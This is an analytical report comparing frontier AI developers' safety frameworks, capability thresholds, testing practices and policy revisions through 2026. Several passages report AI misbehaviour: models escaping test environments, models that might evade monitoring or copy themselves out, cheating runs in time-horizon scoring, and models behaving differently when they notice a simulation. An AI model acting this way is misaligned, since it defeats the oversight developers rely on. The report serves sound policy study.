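Anthropic and OpenAI largely agree on the lower biology threshold, which for both concerns how much a model helps someone with basic technical training. Microsoft appears to mean the same kind of person by "medium-skilled actor". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes Microsoft's High level as including meaningful help with a known weapon for such an actor, for example someone with a scientific education. A biology graduate would probably count as OpenAI's novice, Microsoft's medium-skilled actor and Anthropic's person with a basic technical background.

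These three thresholds still differ a little in how much of an attack they cover. OpenAI's concerns creating a known threat, while Anthropic's also includes deploying the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold is slightly lower, because a model that helped a graduate make a known agent but not deploy it would meet OpenAI's definition and might not meet Anthropic's.

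Magic uses similar language but sets a much higher threshold, which a model reaches when a non-expert can use it to make a viable pandemic agent. Suppose a model raised a graduate's chance of making such an agent from 1% to 5%. OpenAI could reasonably call that fivefold increase meaningful help, but Magic could reasonably say that non-experts still can't do it, because 95% of attempts would fail. G42's threshold refers to someone with only introductory experience of biology. A model has to supply more knowledge to help that person, so it might reach OpenAI's threshold well before G42's.

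At the higher level, Anthropic is unusually specific. It describes a team with millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, who could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. The weapon would have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. OpenAI also considers a threat that could kill millions, but its threshold requires only one expert. OpenAI would also have to treat a model as Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it could make a known, regulated agent without human help. Anthropic has no equivalent route, and its higher threshold wouldn't apply because the agent isn't new.

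Anthropic's earlier wording shows that a threshold can easily cover too much. In the 2025 version that METR quotes, the higher threshold included "substantially accelerating existing processes" in a state weapons programme. Read literally, this could cover many ordinary models, because a good coding and writing assistant can speed up routine work in almost any research programme. Anthropic has since rewritten the threshold, most recently in May 2026, to make the wording "better track the threat model of concern".

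OpenAI and Anthropic base their thresholds mainly on what a model enables someone to do, while Google DeepMind bases its thresholds on whether the model's help leads to additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

Suppose a model raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 1% to 2%, and each success would kill 10,000 people. With one attempt a year, the model adds 100 expected deaths. With 20 attempts a year, it adds 2,000. The model helps each attacker equally in both cases, so OpenAI could classify the model without knowing how many attackers there are. Under Google's definition, the classification could depend on that number. Google assesses the harm in "reference scenarios", which may fix such numbers in advance, but then the result depends on which scenarios it chose.

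Google's practice may be closer to its rivals' than this definition suggests. Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold for each critical level, meant to give warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and plans a response. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold.

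The three companies also differ over which weapons to include. Google's levels cover nuclear and radiological weapons, while Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as an area for further research but sets no threshold for them.

The companies differ more in what they promise to do when a model reaches the higher level. OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its current ASL-3 protections to more uses and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to the threat. It thinks the industry should probably have much stronger protection against theft by then, but it doesn't promise to provide it alone. Google requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before most external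 releases. For further development, it requires only adequate security. If all three companies judged that the same model had reached their higher thresholds, OpenAI would have to halt development, while the other two could continue.

### Cybersecurity

The main difference in cybersecurity is that Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyber operations, although METR listed them among the dangers that the 2025 version covered. The current policy does have a threshold for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them. That might cover a model that attacks its own developer's systems, but it doesn't cover a criminal who uses a model to attack someone else.

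Anthropic restricts its policy to the most severe harms, such as threats to human survival or "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and may consider most cyberattacks too small to qualify. If so, it has a substantive disagreement with OpenAI. OpenAI also restricts its framework to very large harms, but argues that a model able to find and exploit flaws in all software could let a single attacker cause a catastrophe, for example by breaking into military or industrial systems.

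OpenAI gives another reason for its cyber threshold. A model that can break into computer systems might also get past the monitoring and isolation that OpenAI uses to control it, and the company could then lose its ability to manage every other risk. At the High level, OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against the model for large-scale internal use and against criminals before release.

Google has one cyber level and again defines it by expected harm. Whether a model reaches this level therefore depends on defenders as well as on the model's abilities. If defenders were slower than Google expects, a model with the same abilities would cause more harm and could cross the threshold. Google recommends the same security as in biology, arguing that automated defence could offset some of the damage if someone stole the model, and that stricter security would slow innovation. The definition of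 OpenAI's High level does not include defenders' speed, but the company still has to decide what counts as a reasonably well-defended target.

A test result is therefore easiest to connect to a threshold at OpenAI. If a model completes a realistic attack without help, that bears directly on the High threshold. Google would have to estimate the harm implied by the same result, and as the proposed common minimums showed, such estimates rely heavily on guesses. The result would inform Anthropic's judgement but would not count towards any cyber threshold.

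### AI research

All three companies have thresholds for models that automate or speed up AI research, but the levels differ widely. Anthropic's is a twofold speedup, which would fit a year's worth of progress at the old pace into six months. OpenAI's is a fivefold speedup, which would fit it into about ten weeks. Google refers only to progress "substantially accelerating" and gives no number.

METR estimated Anthropic's pace at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is just short of Anthropic's threshold and well under half of OpenAI's. But Google could call that speedup substantial, and if a Google model had caused it, the company might have to treat its own threshold as crossed.

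The companies also differ on cost. Anthropic counts a model as a substitute for its researchers if the model costs up to five times as much as they do. Google's threshold requires "approximately comparable" costs. A model that could do all the work at three times the cost of human staff would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google's.

Google's wording is also ambiguous about how much work the model must automate. The model must do all the work of "any team of researchers" focused on making the company's AI more capable. If "any team" means every team, this is close to Anthropic's threshold, which requires a model that could replace its entire research staff. If it means at least one team, the threshold is far lower, and a company with many specialised teams could reach it long before AI could run all of its research.

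OpenAI's lower threshold is the only one of these that clearly applies while people still do much of the research. At that level, having the model is like giving every researcher a capable engineer, and OpenAI requires only stronger security. Anthropic's current policy has no comparable threshold, although the company acknowledges that an earlier or more easily measured one might be sensible.

All three companies' thresholds for speed compare progress with its past rate, not with the rate it would have had without AI. Suppose new ideas had become harder to find, and progress would have fallen to half its old rate without AI, but AI has brought it back to the old rate. AI has doubled the rate compared with what it would otherwise have been, but the observed rate hasn't changed. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that it wouldn't count this as crossing its threshold, since the trend might stay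 flat. OpenAI's comparison with 2024 and Google's comparison with historical rates would exclude it too. A company could therefore come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing any of the three thresholds, even though this dependence could make it harder for people to check the research.

### Meta, xAI and Cohere

Developers outside these three companies differ even more in how they decide what is dangerous. The descriptions below come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025).

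| Developer | Dangers covered | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario |
| xAI | Malicious use, including cyber and other weapons; loss of control | Numerical thresholds, with a strong emphasis on benchmark scores |
| Cohere | Malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination, insecure code | No capability thresholds |

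Meta's biology scenarios resemble the other companies' thresholds. In one, small groups with low or moderate skill become able to carry out complex laboratory work. But Meta's threshold differs in kind because its model must "uniquely" enable the scenario. Read literally, this means the model wouldn't reach the threshold if another company's public model could already enable the same scenario, however dangerous both models were. Google also considers rival models, but only after its own model has reached a threshold, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At that stage, a lax rival can make a release easier to justify.

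xAI's numerical approach has the advantage that an outsider with access to the model could repeat the test and see whether the score is over the line. This would help only as long as the benchmark still separates dangerous models from harmless ones, and the scores on many public question sets no longer do. Most other companies prefer verbal thresholds. Microsoft explains that these offer "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

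Cohere's framework covers harms that are already common, such as malware and discrimination. OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent different harms, so calling Cohere's a weaker version of it would be misleading. But a Cohere model that could help make a biological weapon wouldn't cross any of Cohere's thresholds.

Some dangers appear in only a few frameworks. Google has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, which it defines as a model's ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation in its Preparedness Framework, but the second document it wrote to show compliance with new laws has risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control. Meta's framework covers neither manipulation nor automated AI research.

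### Two similar models in April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, illustrate the practical effect of differing cyber thresholds. They were the models that completed all 32 steps of the simulated network attack on which Anterola and colleagues based their proposed cyber minimum.

| | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 |
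| 95% interval for the true rate | 3% to 56% | 7% to 65%, later 26% to 88% |
| Developer's cyber thresholds at the time | High and Critical | None |
| Safeguards that a threshold could require | Security controls and protection against misuse at High | None specific to cyber |

The two counts for Mythos Preview needn't conflict. Developers often keep training a model between evaluations, so testers may see different checkpoints (versions saved at different stages), and a newer checkpoint can be more capable under the same name. Comparisons of the companies should therefore give the checkpoint along with the score. Chance could also explain the gap between the two counts. If the true completion rate was 45% both times, two sets of ten runs would still differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time.

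The first count for Mythos Preview is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.5's. The later count is inconclusive evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead, because a gap of four or more completions would arise about one time in nine if both models had a true completion rate of 40%. On this evidence, the two models were broadly similar in their ability to carry out a long attack. If either was ahead, it was Mythos Preview, whose developer, Anthropic, had no cyber threshold.

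At OpenAI, a completed attack was direct evidence of whether a model had reached the High threshold, but the company still had to judge whether the simulated network counted as reasonably well defended. If it decided the model had reached High, its framework required security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and protection against the model itself for large-scale internal use. Anthropic's policy was at version 3.1 from 2 April until version 3.2 took effect on 29 April. The changelog for the later versions records no removal of a cyber threshold, and the current policy has none.

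Anthropic restricted access to its model anyway, supplying Mythos models to approved partners through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their own systems between April and July. So a developer without a formal threshold can still act cautiously in a way that helps defenders.

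In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a wider scheme with three levels of access for security work. Its test of Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, shows how much these levels affect what a user can do. The company ran ten simulated cyber operations five times each at every level. Its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts by a user without special access at the first prompt. With access meant for defenders, four of the 50 attempts succeeded. With access meant for authorised attack testing, the safeguards blocked nothing and 34 succeeded. These results cover only the test's own prompts, and a criminal without special access might succeed by disguising the request.

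OpenAI reached a similar arrangement by applying its threshold. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, concluded that Astra had reached the Critical cyber level, which OpenAI had been unable to rule out in August. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built for security work, and rated it Critical too. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received it at first, with all approved customers due to get access within weeks. By late 2026, both companies were giving their strongest cyber abilities mainly to users they had checked.

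This similarity weakens the claim that Anthropic's lack of a cyber threshold made its releases more dangerous. OpenAI's threshold is still useful because it tells the public which level of ability requires which protections, so outsiders can object if OpenAI releases a Critical model without them. Anthropic could open its strongest cyber tier to many more customers without breaking any promise in its safety framework. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic reviews applicants for that tier with the US government. This is a real check, but it belongs to an access programme that Anthropic can change separately from the framework.

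### Where developers agree

The frameworks agree most closely in substance on known biological weapons. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all treat substantial help to a person with basic scientific training as a reason for stronger safeguards. They could probably accept a common wording without changing much, but they would gain little unless they also agreed on how much help is substantial and how to measure it.

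Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree about AI research mostly in wording. All three consider a large acceleration of it dangerous, but a twofold speedup could exceed one company's threshold and be less than halfway to another's. Google's expected-harm thresholds in biology and cybersecurity are also worded like its competitors' but require different evidence. A common wording that left out the speed, the baseline and the method would hide these disagreements.

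Developers disagree on whether cyber ability needs a formal threshold, whether manipulation belongs in a safety framework, and whether to stop work when a model reaches the highest level of danger. The disagreement about stopping is probably the most important, because two companies with identical biology thresholds would protect the public very differently if one halted development when a model reached the threshold and the other extended its filters. A common minimum that covered only thresholds would leave that difference in place.

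## Whether developers test to different depths

Even with a common threshold, each developer would decide how hard to look for the dangerous ability. Outsiders can compare seven parts of that effort: the range of tests, the number of attempts and computing budget, the elicitation methods, the use of a version without safety training, the time before release, the outside testers and their access, and what the developer publishes. A developer can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, it might run thirty attempts at a task but learn little because the model refuses every time.

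The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the non-profit Future of Life Institute produces twice a year with a panel of outside experts. The latest edition came out in July 2026 and uses evidence up to 3 June, so it doesn't cover models released since then, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists on 9 November.

### Five developers compared

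The table draws on the index's evidence sheets for five of the nine companies in the index. "Not reported" means the Institute found no information about an item, and "Not done" means the evidence shows that the developer left it out.

| Part of testing | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Meta, Muse Spark | xAI, Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
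| Tests of manipulation | Two simulated influence campaigns | Not reported | Study with human participants | Social engineering only | Honesty and flattery only |
| Most attempts per cyber task | 10 | 16 | Not reported | 30 | Not reported |
| Tools and scaffold | Yes | Yes | Yes, as described for Gemini 3 Pro | Yes | Not reported |
| Version with refusals removed or reduced | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Yes |
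| Uplift trial in biology | Not done | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Outside organisations involved before release | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Not reported |
| Longest outside access | Not reported | 2 to 3 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Released the version it tested | Yes | Yes | No, but described the changes | Yes | Not reported |
| Pages on biology and chemistry | 11 | 8 | 1, plus 4 on Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 2, shared with cyber |

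All five developers tested for biological, chemical and cyber abilities in some form. xAI's cyber testing was the most limited, with scores on two public question sets. Its system card does not assign Grok 4.1 a risk level.

The page counts mainly measure how much each developer disclosed. Meta wrote more than twice as many pages on biology and chemistry as OpenAI, yet the Institute's panel gave OpenAI the higher grade for risk assessment.

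Testing a version without refusal training matters because refusals count as failures in a capability score. A model that can do a task 60% of the time but refuses half the requests scores 30%. Google told the Institute that it switches off the filters around a model for outside testers, but the model itself may still refuse.

None of the five developers reported an uplift trial in biology for these models. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, but for Opus 4.7 it used only expert red-teaming, long tasks and automated questions. OpenAI hasn't mentioned a randomised trial since GPT-5. Panoplia Laboratories ran a laboratory trial that included a Google model, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. It compared novices who used AI models with novices who had only the internet.

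The Institute concludes that no company conducts uplift trials for its flagship model. Its evidence shows this only for Anthropic, because the other companies didn't mention any trials. The conclusion is still probably right, since a company that had paid for an expensive trial would usually want credit for it.

Google ran a human study on manipulation, comparing people who talked to the model with people who saw material not produced by AI. Talking to the model raised the odds of a change in belief by a factor of up to 3.6. If 10% of people would otherwise change their minds, about 29% would at that factor. Google judged this to be below its alert threshold. No other company in the table reported a comparable experiment, so nobody can tell whether 3.6 is high or low for a leading model.

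### The same test, run differently

Few tests appear in more than one company's evaluations, and developers rarely run the shared ones in the same way.

| Test | Developers | Differences in method |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | Anthropic, Meta, xAI | Anthropic ran 35 exercises ten times each. Meta allowed up to 30 tries and up to 100 submitted answers per exercise. xAI didn't report the number of tries. |
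| Virology Capabilities Test (laboratory problems) | Anthropic, Google, xAI | Anthropic included questions with images. xAI used only the text questions. |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning competitions) | OpenAI, Meta | OpenAI selected 30 smaller competitions. Meta blocked internet access and kept the competitions out of its training data. |

Opus 4.7 averaged a 96% success rate per try on its Cybench exercises. A far weaker model, with a 10% chance of solving an exercise on each try, would also score about 96% if testers gave it 30 tries per exercise and counted any success as a pass (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). A reader who saw only the two percentages would think the models were equally capable.

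The results of safeguard tests also depend on how many attempts the testers make. Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the success rate is about 7% per attempt, and a developer could truthfully publish either number.

Many other tests are specific to one developer. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research and on 20 problems that had each delayed a project by at least a day. Anthropic had Opus 4.7 try to exploit faults in part of the Firefox browser, giving it five attempts at each of 50 kinds of crash. Google built 50 cyber challenges with a partner and later added harder ones that simulate whole attacks.

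The answers to private tests are less likely to be in a model's training data, and the tasks can closely resemble the work described in a threshold. But outsiders can't repeat these tests, and some are so small that their results are imprecise. If a model solved 5 of OpenAI's 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 9% to 49%.

Developers test AI research ability in very different ways. OpenAI judged GPT-5.5 on four sets of tasks. Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a public set of research problems. Anthropic also ran research tasks, but to decide whether Opus 4.7 had reached its threshold, it relied instead on the pace of its own progress and the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer. The index lists no AI research test that both Anthropic and OpenAI ran.

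Outside testers who work with several developers come closest to a common measure. Apollo Research tested models from OpenAI, Google and Meta for signs of scheming, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for cyber ability. Even these comparisons are imperfect, because developers give the testers different levels of access. OpenAI offered some testers a version without safety training and let them read the model's reasoning, while Google offered at most a model with its filters off.

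### How settings and scoring change a result

Developers often give a model more time to reason when they want to see its full ability, but this can lower its scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on Google's cyber tests with Deep Think, an extended reasoning mode, than without it. Google tested the model both ways and found that it reached the company's cyber alert threshold. For biology, AI research and manipulation, the index lists only Deep Think results. If the mode also lowered scores in those areas, Google underestimated the model's abilities there.

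Training can also make test results harder to interpret. Anthropic experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. If a model scores lower after such training, ordinary tests can't show whether the ability is gone or is still there and could be brought back with further training.

Scoring rules can matter more than any of these settings. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

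A tester can count a run with cheating as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 20 succeed by cheating and 40 fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the tester leaves those runs out. A time horizon magnifies these differences. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the success rates for tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the curve slopes gently, a modest change in the rates changes that length a lot.

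The best rule for scoring runs with cheating depends on the purpose. Such a run shows that a model can find and use a flaw in its surroundings, which is worrying in itself, but not that it can do the work. A developer with a threshold at 40 hours could use METR's estimates to place GPT-5.6 Sol far below the threshold or far above it, and none of the commitments developers made at Seoul would settle which placement is right.

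### Time, access and disclosure

OpenAI and Google each told the Institute that their outside testers had at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. METR's later study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks. The index gives no figure for how long any developer's own tests lasted. A short test is less reassuring when it supports a release than when it supports more caution, as OpenAI's few days with Astra did.

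Developers also differ in when outside testing finishes. OpenAI's outside testers finished with GPT-5.5 after its staff had begun using the model widely, whereas Meta's finished before wide internal use. Tests that end after wide internal use begins but before release can still protect the public from misuse, but they come too late to warn the company before employees start using a model that might sabotage work or copy itself out of the company's systems.

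Developers also differ in what triggers testing. According to a Future of Life Institute comparison of frameworks from late 2025, Anthropic required full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of further training. OpenAI tested every model its framework covered before release, and Google ran tests at intervals it could adjust. Under Anthropic's rule at the time, three successive increases of 50%, which multiply effective compute by about 3.4, would not have triggered full tests unless six months had passed. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

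Published results can understate how much testing outsiders did. OpenAI decides what its system cards say about outside tests, and testers need its approval to publish anything about the period before release. Some of the testers' findings stay private, partly because government testers prefer it. Google writes its own summary of what outside testers found. A short passage in a system card may therefore reflect a brief test or a long one that the developer chose not to describe.

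Some developers pay members of the public to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person whose jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on all five of its biology questions. xAI pays for reports of ordinary security faults, but its programme explicitly excludes the model's behaviour, so getting Grok to explain how to make a weapon would not earn a reward.

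Four of the nine companies in the index (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no safety framework by June 2026. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one at Seoul. The Institute found almost no information from any of the four about dangerous-capability tests. Z.ai did publish a score of 43.2% for its GLM-5 model on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in real software. Anthropic used the same test in its cyber risk assessment, but Z.ai presented the score as a measure of performance.

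The absence of a framework means different things in different countries. The Institute notes that Chinese companies may look to government standards, including drafts, while American companies publish their own policies. However, it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly covers how to assess the most severe AI risks.

Mistral gave a different reason, telling the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral lets users download and modify its models, so some of the index's measures, such as those on monitoring users, do fit it poorly. But releasing models openly doesn't justify testing them less.

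### Deeper tests need containment

A realistic test of cyber ability gives a model hacking tools, time and a network to attack. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a Linux computer and hacking software, and Meta let Muse Spark install extra programs during its tests. These conditions show more of what a model can do, but they make mistakes in the set-up more dangerous.

This danger became real in 2026, in the escapes from test environments that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed before the White House accord. Such harm can occur before a developer decides whether to release the model, so a release threshold does not prevent it.

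Developers that sign the Seoul commitments agree to test their models, but the commitments don't specify how to isolate a model during tests. A developer could follow the text, test more deeply than its rivals and put outsiders at greater risk in the process. Any common minimum for testing depth would therefore need to include containment, such as separation from the internet, limits on the credentials a model can use, and people or software able to stop a run.

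Containment makes tests less realistic. Google left out two RE-Bench tasks because they need internet access, so it didn't learn how Gemini would do on them. A simulated internet can restore some of the realism, but building one takes time, and a capable model may notice the simulation and behave differently.

The disclosed cases don't show that these three companies are worse at containing models than other developers, because a developer that runs only multiple-choice questions has little to contain, and one that monitors its tests poorly may not notice an escape. Anthropic has used the experience to widen its tests. The company writes in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that its alignment tests now include impossible tasks, longer tasks and scenarios based on real incidents.

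### How the index scores developers

The index has 37 indicators in six areas, one of which is risk assessment. Seven experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade for the areas they knew. The Institute averaged their grades in each area and then averaged the areas. It set no weights for the indicators, so one expert could give the most weight to outside testers and another to elicitation.

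| Company | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

The overall grade is a poor measure of testing depth because it also covers matters such as whistleblowing and military use. xAI, for example, ranks below Z.ai overall but above it on risk assessment. The three leaders each get a C+ for risk assessment, which on the Institute's scale is between the grades for partial assessments with little outside input and for robust assessments. The Institute ranks OpenAI first on risk assessment because its tests are broader and its outside testers more varied, but the difference is too small to change the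 letter grade.

The grades also mix testing with disclosure. The indicator for elicitation assesses how clearly a company explains its methods, so a company that drew out its model's abilities thoroughly but published nothing about it would score badly. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

Companies could fill some gaps by answering a survey, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond. Some of the index's information on access for outside testers comes from the survey, so these four are at a disadvantage they could have avoided by responding.

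The index is also inconsistent in a few places. Its summary lists OpenAI as the only company to disclose how outside testing related to internal use, but its evidence sheet includes Meta's answer on the same point. The summary also lists Meta as offering rewards for finding catastrophic risks, while the sheet describes a programme limited to privacy and security. These inconsistencies hardly affect the broad ranking, but they are a reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

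### How much of the difference is real

Of the 50 entries in the table of five developers, 15 are "not reported", including seven for xAI. xAI's testing could be about as broad as Google's if it did everything it did not report. But if it did none of those things, it released Grok 4.1 without using outside testers, giving the model tools in tests or checking its ability to do AI research.

A gap in the record may or may not mean that a developer skipped a test. Z.ai told the Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found no commitment to full elicitation in xAI's framework, yet xAI tested Grok 4.1 with safeguards removed.

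Missing evidence still counts against a developer to some extent. A company has good reason to withhold the details of a weapons test, but not the number of attempts, the length of the test or the name of an outside tester. A company that had tested thoroughly would normally gain by publishing these facts. The apparent gap in testing between developers that describe broad tests and those that publish almost nothing is therefore probably mostly real, although its size is unknown.

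The differences among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are better documented and so more certain, but they aren't enough to rank the four by depth of testing. Meta allowed three times as many tries on Cybench as Anthropic did, but it used a simple scaffold, and ten tries with a better scaffold might have revealed more. Meta also listed eight outside organisations while Anthropic listed one, but some of Meta's eight helped to design or interpret tests instead of running their own.

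Such differences can also change quickly. Frontier Design and METR tested Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026, and Anthropic reports that results from outside tests matched its conclusion about the model's AI research ability. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* reports that the company described "extensive" testing of the single model underlying Fable 5.2 and the less restricted Mythos 5.2. Tests of that model's abilities apply to both products, but each product's safeguards need a separate test, because Fable blocks most cyber tasks and Mythos is meant for them.

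## Whether commitments last when developers can rewrite them

A developer can change its framework as well as its tests. The Seoul commitments allow this if the company publishes the change and its reasons. Standards could loosen over time, because a company has more reason to weaken a threshold once its models get close enough for the threshold to matter.

### Eleven revisions

Anthropic has revised its framework most often and publishes a dated list of the changes. OpenAI explained its one major revision in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The last column of the table shows whether each change made the framework stricter or looser, which in several cases is a matter of judgement.

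| Date | Framework | Main change | Reason given | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of every three | Avoiding rushed tests | Looser |
| Mar 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two | Clarifying when models need more than ASL-3 | Stricter |
| Apr 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Only two capability levels; persuasion removed; competitor clause and reports on safeguards added | Focusing on the risks that matter most | Mixed |
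| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Described as minor | Looser |
| Sep 2025 | Google 3 | New threshold for harmful manipulation | Lessons from earlier versions | Stricter |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Pause promise dropped; some safeguards become recommendations to the industry; risk reports added | Competition, unclear thresholds, politics | Mixed |
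| 2 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | AI research threshold tied to the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity | Clearer wording | Looser |
| Apr 2026 | Google 3.1 | Lower capability levels and a higher security standard | Earlier warning | Stricter |
| 29 Apr 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Not stated | Stricter |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Matching the threat more closely | Unclear |
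| Jul 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI that only keeps progress at its old pace doesn't cross the AI research threshold | Clarification | Looser |

Four revisions loosened a framework, four tightened one, two did both, and one could be classed as either. This count is of limited use because a revision that gives the trust the right to request a review counts as much as one that removes a promise to pause.

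Anthropic made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet just before it had to meet it. The standard originally excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

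On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 similarly removed an AI research threshold, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had again acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached this threshold. The remaining threshold concerns a doubling of the pace of progress, which requires much more capable models. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also stopped promising an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, which the old threshold had required.

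Version 3.1 then resolved an ambiguity in the company's favour. Readers could have taken the new threshold to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, but Anthropic clarified that it meant a doubling of the pace of progress. Suppose half of all progress comes from researchers' work and half from added computing power. If AI made the researchers twice as productive, progress would run at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 = 1.5 times its old pace. That would cross the threshold under the reading Anthropic rejected, but researchers would have to become three times as productive to cross it under the one it chose.

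The October 2024 change looks more like learning from experience. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the framework and reported several lapses. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as giving the model several attempts or prompting it to reason step by step. The company concluded that a three-month cycle led to rushed work. The longer cycle gave testers more time but halved the number of test rounds a year.

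Google's revisions are the clearest evidence against a general decline in commitments. Google added lower capability levels, which require it to act earlier, when its models were already strong enough for such levels to matter.

### Anthropic's two lists

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. On its own, the company will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds and publish a risk report every three to six months. It will also describe the abilities of models that could carry out serious sabotage and how it monitors them. At the AI research threshold, it will pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects that it says are not hard commitments.

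The recommendations to the industry are more demanding. At certain thresholds, developers should give a strong argument that their models don't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, and should protect the models against theft by the most capable states. The earlier policy presented some of these measures as Anthropic's own duties.

Anthropic also used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped this language. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change with the company's usual argument against pausing on its own. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, a freedom any company has without a written policy.

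Version 3.0 weakened promises about future models without lowering any protection already in place. In exchange, Anthropic has to explain more of its reasoning. The board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. Anthropic could even report that the risk from the industry as a whole is unacceptable and still carry on. Williams and Freund doubt that such a report would cause as much alarm as a pause.

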